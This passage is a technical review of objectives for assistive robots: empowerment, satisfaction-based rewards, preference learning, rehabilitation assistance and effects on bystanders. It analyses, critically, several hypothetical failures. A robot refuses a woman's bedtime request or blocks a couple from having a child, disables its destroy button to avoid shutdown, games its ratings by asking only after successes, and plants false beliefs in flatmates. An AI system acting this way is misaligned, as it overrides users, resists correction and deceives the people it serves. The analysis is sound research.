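Empowerment depends on what would happen if the person acted differently. People mostly rate their sense of control on what actually happened, so these ratings do not measure empowerment.

Collier and colleagues' blending rule shows how the two differ. This table assumes that the woman pushes the joystick fully and that the computer's command has the same speed as hers. The second column gives the share of all directions in which she could still send the arm by pushing the right way. The third shows how far the arm strays from her push if she pushes at right angles to the computer's direction.

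| Computer's share $\alpha$ | Directions she can still choose | Gap between her push and the arm's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0° |
| 0.25 | 100% | 18° |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45° |
| 0.75 | 3% | 72° |
| 1 | only the computer's | 90° |

At $\alpha = 0.25$ the arm no longer goes where she pushes, so the comparator model predicts a weaker sense of agency. But she can still send it anywhere by aiming about 19° further from the computer's direction. If the robot's model of the arm uses a fixed number of directions, her empowerment over its direction is unchanged. Above one half, no push can make up for the computer's share, and she loses influence. Participants' sense of agency fell mostly in the middle of the range, which fits either column, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two they were responding to.

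Collier and colleagues suggest using the gap in the last column, which they call the disagreement angle, as a live estimate of one part of sense of agency. It is easy to calculate, and larger angles tended to go with lower ratings. But if the woman wants the can and pushes straight at it while the computer heads for it too, the angle is 0° at every setting, including $\alpha = 1$, where she couldn't have steered anywhere else. She might well feel in complete control until she wants the napkin instead.

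Conversely, a typist with a shuffled keyboard keeps all her empowerment but is unlikely to feel in control.

Neither Javdani and colleagues nor Collier and colleagues calculated anyone's empowerment, so their results can't show whether a robot that raised it would make people feel more in control. Reddy and colleagues came closer in their scrambled-mouse experiment. They asked people how much control they felt and scored their influence over the cursor, but the score combined influence with consistency. Du and colleagues also asked about control, but their copilot's bonus didn't isolate the player's influence. A proper test would estimate each participant's influence from recordings of their actions and compare it with that participant's ratings of control across several levels of help.

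## Using satisfaction and preferences as a reward

Researchers usually collect satisfaction ratings after a robot has finished learning, to judge what it learned. A designer could also make the ratings, or the preferences behind them, part of what the robot maximises. The preferences can come from the designer's assumptions, from the robot's inferences about the user, or from the user's comparisons of different versions of the robot's help.

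### Penalties the designer writes in advance

Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, released a simulator in which robot arms help a person with six tasks, including eating, dressing and bathing in bed. At each step, the robot receives a task reward $r_R$ plus a preference reward:

$$r_H(s) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\, \omega_i\, C_i(s)$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of something people tend to dislike, $\omega_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the preference applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't. Spilling food or water on the person has a weight of 1, the arm's speed 0.25, pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target 0.05, and touching the person elsewhere 0.01. Every simulated person has the same weights.

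A formula like this can penalise something its designers did not intend. For a one-armed robot, the speed penalty at each step is twice the gripper's speed, and the simulator runs at ten steps a second. Moving the gripper one metre incurs a total penalty of 5 points at any speed, because a faster movement is penalised more per step but takes fewer steps. Leaving aside discounting, the term therefore discourages long movements instead of the fast ones it is supposed to discourage.

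Penalties can also make the task harder to learn. In one of the six tasks, the robot had to lift a person's arm back onto the bed. It often used the thin edge of its tool, which pressed hard on the skin and brought a large penalty. The highest-scoring robot succeeded in only 8% of trials, compared with 88% for feeding. Erickson and colleagues say the robots had trouble learning to lift the arm while respecting the person's preferences, though the task itself may also be hard.

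*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster simulator in which people differ in the ranges of force and speed they prefer and in how much they dislike being poked repeatedly. The designers still decide how much these preferences count in total. A robot can earn as much reward from preferences as from the task when scratching or bathing someone, but only 40% as much when feeding them or brushing their teeth. It isn't obvious that people care relatively less about how a robot feeds them than about how it washes them.

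Hinckeldey and colleagues trained a robot with the five simulated people who cared most about speed, then tested it with 625 others. It did much worse with the new people, almost entirely because it didn't adapt to their preferences. The test was deliberately hard, and the gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people or with a random sample. But assistive robots often serve people with unusual needs, so this harder test may be the relevant one.

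### Letting users choose

In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) asked users for their preferences before the robot started. Thirty able-bodied adults, with an average age of 26, had robot arms bring an empty spoon to their mouths, fit a shoe and help them into a jacket. They chose how fast the robot should move, how much it should speak and one setting specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. The robot's planner received a penalty for each action that went against these choices, so it could still override a choice if the rest of the plan made up for the penalty. For the shoe and the jacket, the task-specific "preference" was how far the person could move their foot or arm, which is information about ability.

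Each person did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed their choices and the other deliberately departed from them. In the remaining task, neither run followed them. People correctly identified which run had used their preferences, or that they couldn't tell, 72% of the time. They also rated their agreement with the statement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences:

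| Task | One run used their preferences | Neither run did |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 3.85 | 3.0 |
| Shoe | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Jacket | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| All tasks | 4.02 | 3.27 |

Canal and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied when the robot used their preferences. They report a statistically significant result for the shoe task, the jacket task and all tasks together, but not for feeding alone.

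This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People didn't rate the two runs separately, and they had to guess which run the statement referred to. Anyone who guessed wrong and agreed was praising the run that ignored their choices. The people who guessed right agreed slightly more (4.11), which suggests the effect is real. But they knew what the study was about, and the comparison run was designed to go against their wishes. The study shows that people prefer getting what they asked for to getting something else, but not that they prefer it to a sensible default.

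### Inferring a preference nobody has stated

Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, treat the preferences as hidden. The person and the robot have different rewards:

$$r_H(\xi) = r_{\text{task}}(\xi) + r_{\text{pref}}(\xi; w), \qquad r_R(\xi) = r_{\text{task}}(\xi) + r_{\text{pref}}(\xi; \hat{w})$$

Here $\xi$ is everything that happens in one attempt, $w$ is how much the person cares about spills, stray contact and excessive force, and $\hat{w}$ is the robot's estimate of $w$. To form the estimate, the robot considers many possible weights and favours those under which recent attempts went well:

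$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j r_{\text{pref}}(\xi_j; w)\Big)$$

The robot then mixes the result with its earlier estimates. Suppose a woman cares either only about spills or only about force, and her recent meals involved no spills but 2 points of excessive force. Her preference reward is 0 if she cares about spills and −2 if she cares about force, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to her caring about spills.

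A lack of spills can suggest that a person dislikes them, because people act to avoid what they dislike. But when the robot is holding the spoon, there may be no spills only because the robot has a steady arm.

In simulated feeding with four kinds of user, a robot trained on the task reward alone earned the user an average total reward of 109.1, compared with 118.7 for the full method. Most of the gain came from a separate part of the system that predicts how the person is about to move, which alone raised the total to 118.2. Inferring preferences reduced the penalty for spills from 2.9 to 0.7. It also seems to have reduced excessive force, but the paper gives two different values for the baseline's penalty (4.6 and 18.6), so the size of the overall improvement is unclear.

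Qin and colleagues describe these results as higher user satisfaction, which they calculated with a formula whose weights they chose, without ratings from any person. The robot also made its estimates over a long training process, but a real user would want it to learn her preferences within a few meals.

### Tuning from pairwise choices

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each one a score. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used such choices to tune Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that moves the legs of the person wearing it. They assume that each walking pattern $x$ has a hidden value $f(x)$ to the user, who prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ with probability

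$$\Phi\left(\frac{f(x_1)-f(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent the user's judgements are. If two patterns are equally good, the probability is 50%. If one is better by $\sigma$, it is 76%, and if it is better by $2\sigma$, it is 92%. The computer also assumes that similar patterns have similar values, so each answer gives it information about several of them.

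Three able-bodied people each took 20 walks in the exoskeleton. The computer chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, and after each walk the person said whether they liked it more or less than the last one. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Afterwards, each person tried the step lengths that the computer had rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the order the computer predicted, which would happen by chance only once in 216 tries. This is a good result for such a small study, but the study tested only one setting, step length. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to many settings at once in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* and found that users differ in what they value in a gait.

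### Preferred settings and energy savings

Designers often tune exoskeletons to minimize the wearer's energy use. With Atalante, energy use gave no information about preferences because the machine does the walking. Other exoskeletons assist the wearer's own steps, and with these, saving energy can conflict with satisfying preferences. *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* reports that the settings people preferred on a hip exoskeleton were not the ones at which they used less energy. People may be unable to sense how much energy they are using, or they may care more about stability and comfort.

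A newer study, *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found less of a conflict. Eleven people without walking impairments adjusted four timings of a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill, and took about 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. The settings they chose reduced their energy use by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton without assistance, or by an estimated 13.1% compared with not wearing it. Changing any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so small departures from the most efficient timing probably increase it only slightly.

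Earlier research suggests that assistance of this strength could save 20% to 25% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton. Some of the difference may come from favoring comfort, but these people had also never used an exoskeleton before, and practice increases the savings.

Users' average sense of agency fell from 0.80 without assistance to 0.49 with it (on a scale up to 1), even when they had chosen the settings themselves.

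### Problems with ratings as a reward

People can't supply nearly as many ratings as a robot needs to learn a task from scratch. Erickson and colleagues trained each robot on 50,000 simulated trials of 20 seconds. With a real person, the trials alone would take about 278 hours. Twenty walks were enough for the exoskeleton because it could already walk and the computer had only 15 step lengths to choose from. Ratings are therefore much better suited to adjusting the help a robot already gives than to teaching it how to help.

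Ratings also come after the task, so if a woman gives breakfast 4 out of 7, the robot can't tell whether the spoon moved too fast or the tea was cold. Her rating can't reflect effects that appear later, such as a sore shoulder the next morning or weaker muscles after a month of being carried.

People's expectations affect their ratings too. Sen objected to judging lives by satisfaction partly because people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to be content with very little. Someone who has not been able to get down her hallway for years might rate a robot highly even if it leaves the hallway blocked and only brings her a magazine.

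Finally, a robot can raise its ratings without helping the person do more. Suppose it succeeds at 60% of tasks, and she rates it 6 after a success and 2 after a failure. Its average is 4.4 if she rates every task, but 6 if the robot asks for ratings only after successes. It could also learn to apologise charmingly or to volunteer only for easy jobs. Some pleasing behaviour is worth having, since a polite robot is nicer to live with, but it becomes a problem when the robot can earn the same reward by being charming as by opening a door.

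### What only the user can judge

The best reply to these objections is that only the user can say how help should feel. A robot that feeds someone gently and one that does it roughly may deliver the same food in the same time and leave the user with the same individual power. Schäfer and colleagues found that preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, so a designer couldn't have guessed them. They also point out that researchers who could measure every relevant factor still wouldn't know how to weight them. A user does this weighting herself when she picks a setting.

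Low expectations are also less of a problem for questions like these. A woman may have learned not to expect much mobility, but she is unlikely to be wrong about whether the spoon hurts. A designer who dismisses her ratings because she has "adapted" is substituting his own judgement for hers, which is a familiar experience for many disabled people. Her ratings seem more trustworthy on how the robot should help than on whether she should be able to get down the hallway at all.

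### The blocked corridor with numbers

Suppose the robot in the blocked hallway can carry the woman, clear the boxes or wait for instructions. If it carries her now, it can do so again later, but only when it isn't busy. She has depended on caregivers for years and dislikes help she hasn't asked for. These scores are invented, and 10 is best:

| Behaviour | Success | Time | Ability | Satisfaction |
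|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry her | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Clear the boxes | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Wait | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

A designer who wants to take all four into account could maximise a weighted average. The next table shows the totals when the weights are equal, and when one measure gets 70% of the weight and the other three get 10% each:

| Weights | Carry her | Clear the boxes | Wait | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
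| Equal | 6.75 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Carry |
| Mostly success | 8.1 | 7.4 | 4.8 | Carry |
| Mostly time | 8.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 | Carry |
| Mostly ability | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | Clear |
| Mostly satisfaction | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 | Wait |

Each behaviour scores highest under some set of weights. With equal weights, carrying scores highest by a narrow margin, but if the designer moves just over 2.5 percentage points of weight from time to ability, clearing does. It is hard to see how anyone could justify weights that precisely. The scales matter as much as the weights, because doubling the points for each minute has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight on time.

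### A minimum level of ability

Instead of giving ability a weight, the designer could require a minimum level $A_{\min}$ and let the robot maximise satisfaction among the behaviours that meet it:

$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \text{satisfaction}(\pi_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ability}(\pi_r) \ge A_{\min}$$

With a minimum ability score of 4, the robot can't wait, however much she would like it to, so it clears the boxes, which she prefers to being carried. If it maximised speed under the same constraint, it would carry her. With a minimum of 6, only clearing is allowed. A weighted average would let enough satisfaction make up for any loss of ability, but a constraint rules out every behaviour below the minimum. However, ability above the minimum earns no credit, so when the minimum is 4, clearing's score of 9 gives it no advantage over carrying's 5.

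Qin and colleagues do something similar with task success. Their robot uses its estimate of the user's preferences only after its success rate is high enough, so it learns to deliver the food before it learns to be gentle.

The designer still has to choose the minimum, and a fixed number can be paternalistic. Waiting leaves the woman's ability at 2, so a minimum of 4 forces the robot to act against her wishes. The designer could instead set the minimum at the ability she would have if the robot did nothing. The robot could then wait, but it couldn't stack the boxes in front of another door, even if she would rate it highly for tidying the hallway.

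The better choice depends partly on whether her 9 for waiting is a considered wish or a habit. After a month with a clear hallway, she might rate clearing 9 and waiting 4. A robot that maximised her current ratings would keep waiting and never find this out. A robot could instead offer to clear the hallway for a trial period, then ask her to rate both options again.

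## When more options for the user are not better help

Requiring a robot to keep a person's abilities above a minimum level prevents it from leaving her stuck, but can also prevent it from helping her when she wants to give up some of her options. Many of the things people want most rule out other options. A score for one person's options also leaves out whether she could manage without the robot and what happens to everyone else in the room.

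### Decisions that close off other options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family choosing to have a child. The parents will have far fewer holiday options, but nobody wants an assistive robot to get in the way of people having children. The paper describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

Suppose a woman who uses a power wheelchair wants a robot to lift her into bed each night. In her chair she can get to any of four rooms, so a robot that looks an hour ahead calculates her empowerment as 2 bits. In bed she can't go anywhere, so her empowerment is 0 bits. A robot maximizing her empowerment would therefore leave her in her chair all night, for the same reason that Du and colleagues' copilot hovered instead of landing.

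Individual power, which measures how many goals she could attain, does slightly better. If the list contains the four rooms and "in bed", and the robot would lift her whenever she asked, she has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If it would refuse, she has 2 bits, so the robot gains 0.32 bits by being willing. But once she is in bed, she has attained one goal and lost the other four until morning, which leaves $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Suppose the robot adds up her power over ten hours and assumes a one-in-five chance each hour that she will ask to go to bed. The expected total is about 10.4 bits if it is willing to lift her and 20 bits if it refuses.

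Requiring the robot to leave her with at least the ability she would have if it did nothing wouldn't help either. If the robot did nothing, she would stay in her chair with four rooms within reach, so lifting her into bed would break the rule.

One fix is to have the robot look further ahead. She can get to all four rooms in the morning, so going to bed only delays those goals by about eight hours. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, each room is still worth $0.99^8 = 0.92$ to her when she lies down. With an exponent of 2, her individual power is $\log_2(1 + 4 \times 0.85) = 2.14$ bits, more than the 2 bits she has in the chair with a robot that refuses. This works well for bedtime, but much less well for a child, because the parents lose other options for years, and some of them permanently.

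*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* allows goals about a whole course of events, so the designer could also put the commitment itself on the list. A robot that made it impossible to bring up a child would then score lower. But the discount for delay runs until the goal is guaranteed, which here might take 18 years. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year and an exponent of 2, the goal adds only 0.16 to the sum, compared with 1 for something the parents can have at once.

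Even without discounting, having a child counts as one goal among many. Suppose a couple's list has 20 holiday destinations and one child, and they could attain any of the 21, which gives them 4.39 bits. If the robot prevents them from having a child, they have 4.32 bits. If they have the child and can then reach only five of the destinations, they have 2.58 bits. The robot therefore scores higher by preventing them from having a child, even though that is what they want most.

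### Doing what the person says

Maybe the robot should just do what the user tells it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues that a robot maximising the paper's measure of human power would eventually obey, because otherwise the user couldn't achieve the goal behind the order. The robot might first ask the user to confirm the order, in case it was a mistake.

In the paper's example, a person wants one of two things and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she fails to confirm an order, she has to start again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. The robot asks once and then obeys, because a second question would take more time and give her another chance to answer wrongly, which would lower her capability slightly.

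That behaviour is sensible, but the example doesn't settle the bedtime problem. The robot considers only the person's power at that moment, and it has to commit to obeying after some number of confirmations, so it can't simply refuse. A robot that also considered her power later in the night could have a reason to refuse, as in the ten-hour calculation.

Another result in the same paper makes this worry more serious. If the robot had both a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable only the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. The robot therefore has most reason to resist orders with permanent consequences, and a family's decision to have a child also has permanent consequences.

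A better rule for a competent adult is probably that the robot carries out a confirmed order about her own life even if her score goes down. This has to be a separate rule because maximising her ability doesn't guarantee it. The rule covers only what people tell the robot. Most couples don't tell their household robot that they are trying for a baby, so the robot also needs a general reason to stay out of decisions like that.

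### Ability with the robot and ability without it

A robot can help a person do more while it is there but leave her able to do less on her own. This problem is familiar in rehabilitation robots, which guide a weak arm or leg through exercises to help the patient relearn to move it. If the robot does all the work, the patient completes every exercise but may get little practice moving the limb herself.

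Designers therefore often have the robot *assist as needed*, meaning that it gives only as much help as the patient needs to finish the movement. A simple version adjusts the robot's force after each attempt:

$$F_{t+1} = f\,F_t + g\,e_t$$

Here $F_t$ is the robot's force on attempt $t$, $e_t$ is how far the arm fell short, $g$ controls how strongly the robot reacts, and $f$ controls how quickly help fades. Suppose lifting the arm takes 10 newtons, of which the patient supplies 6 and the robot 4. If she eases off to 5, the arm falls short and the robot adds force until it supplies the other 5. With $f = 1$, it keeps supplying 5, and she can ease off again and again until the robot is lifting her arm by itself. With $f = 0.9$, the robot's force drops by a tenth after each accurate movement, so her arm starts to sag unless she pushes harder.

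In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Motor Recovery*, Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) tested a controller of this general kind with stroke patients. Without the fading term, patients reduced their effort and let the robot do the work, which researchers call "slacking". Adding the term made them contribute more. This is good evidence about effort during an exercise, but it doesn't show that patients who slack recover less in the long run.

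To find out what patients have learned, researchers have to take the robot away before they measure. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) did this in a large trial, *Robot Assisted Training for the Upper Limb after Stroke*. They randomly assigned 770 people with moderate or severe arm problems to robot-assisted training, to the same amount of extra arm therapy without a robot, or to usual care. Both kinds of training took 45 minutes, three times a week, for 12 weeks. At three months, the researchers tested how well people could use the arm by themselves:

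| Group | Reached the target improvement |
|---|---|
| Robot-assisted training | 44% |
| Extra therapy without a robot | 50% |
| Usual care | 42% |

Neither kind of training was significantly better than usual care. So a robot can help someone through many movements without clearly improving how she uses her arm afterwards. But the robot group did no worse than usual care, so the trial gives no sign that the robot's help reduced anyone's skill. The trial also didn't compare a robot that assists as needed with one that does all the work.

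### Taking the robot away before scoring

The choice of when to measure can reverse which robot looks better. Suppose a woman is relearning ten everyday tasks, and a designer compares full help with help as needed. The success rates below are invented, and individual power uses an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay:

| Kind of help | Success with robot | Success alone, after six weeks | Power with robot | Power alone |
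|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 40% | 3.17 bits | 0.68 bits |
| As needed | 90% | 70% | 3.02 bits | 2.29 bits |

Full help scores slightly higher than help as needed if the robot is still there when the designer calculates the score, but much lower if the robot is gone.

Heitzig and Potham suggest including a chance of breakdown in the robot's world model, which is a compromise between these two scores. At each step, this chance has to be greater than $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor the robot applies to future power. With a step of one day and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, for example, it would have to exceed 1% a day, so the robot would typically expect to break down within about a hundred days. Heitzig and Potham don't test this.

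How much the compromise protects her depends on the probability $q$ that the designer assigns to the robot not working when she needs it. In the example, her average success rate is $0.95 - 0.55q$ after full help and $0.90 - 0.20q$ after help as needed. These are equal when $q$ is one in seven, so a designer who assumed a 10% chance of breakdown would still choose full help. The robot's model also has to include her strength and skill in the state and predict several weeks ahead. Otherwise the two kinds of help appear to leave her equally able to manage alone, and the chance of a breakdown gives the robot no reason to let her practise.

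Scoring an assistive robot only on what the user can do alone would be a mistake for many users. Someone with a complete spinal cord injury won't regain the use of her arms by struggling with a spoon, and someone with a progressive disease may have better uses for her energy. The score for these users should measure what they can do with the robot, and include some protection against breakdowns. Many people are somewhere in between, and may want to practise dressing themselves but not opening jars. A robot can't infer which tasks they want to practise from their success rates, so it would have to ask.

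### People the robot is not there to help

When an objective is based on a person's influence or ability, the designer must choose that person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that reversing one sign would make its method reduce a chosen person's influence. A robot can also accidentally reduce the influence of someone its designer never considered.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies this problem for a *bystander*, a person who shares the space with the user but whom the robot isn't there to help. It compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

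$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. For example, if a flatmate's effective empowerment over an afternoon totals 50 bits with the reference assistant and 30 with the trained one, the trained assistant has reduced it by 20 bits.

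The experiments use small simulated grids of five squares by five, with walls, movable boxes, a user and a bystander. Both people head for goal squares by the shortest route, and get a new goal whenever they reach one. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's goal. This table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander:

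| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper summarises this as disempowerment in 27% to 96% of environments and calls it a general phenomenon. The lower percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the definition counts any loss, however small, relative to an assistant that acts at random. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could therefore count as disempowering in about half of the environments. At 27%, the bystander was at least as well off as with the random assistant in nearly three quarters of them.

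The differences between the two objectives were not significant when the assistant could only push or pull nearby boxes, but they were highly significant when it could move any box, and even larger when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. More capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When maximising empowerment, an assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander significantly less often than one that had to push and pull, perhaps because it could help the user in more ways without getting in the bystander's way.

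The paper suggests that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because his movements added noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. But according to an appendix, the assistant was given the user's goal. If so, a simpler explanation is that a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that he would move at random.

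The assistant could still harm the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him didn't help the user.

Effective empowerment is defined to reflect how people and the assistant behave, but the published algorithm estimates it by having everyone move at random for three steps. The estimate therefore accounts for where the assistant has left the boxes but not for how the assistant would respond if the bystander tried to get past, so an assistant that always stepped into his path might look harmless.

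### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The same researchers tried this in 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. Bystanders reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often.

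That disadvantage to the user isn't necessarily a flaw, since a robot should sometimes inconvenience its user for the sake of others. But a plain sum also allows one person to lose nearly everything if the other gains enough. The sum is 6 bits whether two people have 3 bits each or one has 5 and the other has 1.

*A Fair Objective* combines people's individual power in a way that favours whoever has least:

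$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$, and $\xi$ controls how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each score $-\log_2(\tfrac18 + \tfrac18) = 2$. With 5 bits and 1 bit, they score $-\log_2(\tfrac1{32} + \tfrac12) \approx 0.91$. Giving the stronger person another bit raises the score only to 0.96, while giving it to the weaker person raises the score to 1.83. An assistive robot's user will often have the least power of anyone at home, so a robot using this formula would usually direct its help to her, though it might not if she lived with a toddler, who could have even less power.

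Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ because it protects a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit of power each, the score is 0. If one of them loses that bit, the score can't rise above 0, however much power the other gains.

This protection fails with more people. Three people with 1 bit each score −0.58. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the score rises to −0.32, so the robot would take away that person's last choice. To protect one person against gains by $k$ others, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$, which is about 6.6 in a care home with 100 residents. A designer who tested the robot in a two-person flat would have to remember to raise $\xi$ before moving it to the care home.

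The formula depends on several other assumptions:

- Everyone counts equally, so the user has no special claim on a robot that may have been bought for her.
- Bits mean the same thing for different people. If the designer listed 32 goals for one person and two for another, and both could attain all of theirs, they would have 5 bits and 1 bit because of the lists alone.
- The designer has settled who counts. Adding a third person with 3 bits to the pair with 3 bits each lowers the score from 2 to 1.42, so a robot that could decide whom to include would have a reason to leave people out.

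Including everyone also gives the robot reasons to manage people's relationships. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that the robot might make people hold false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach their goals. If two flatmates don't trust each other, for example, it might falsely tell each that the other has promised to keep the hallway clear. This could well work, but most people would not want a robot that did it.

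Nobody seems to have tested the formula with more than one person. Heitzig and Potham's locked-door experiment included only one. A natural test would be to run the formula on the grids with a bystander, compare it with the plain sum, and measure how much help the user loses.
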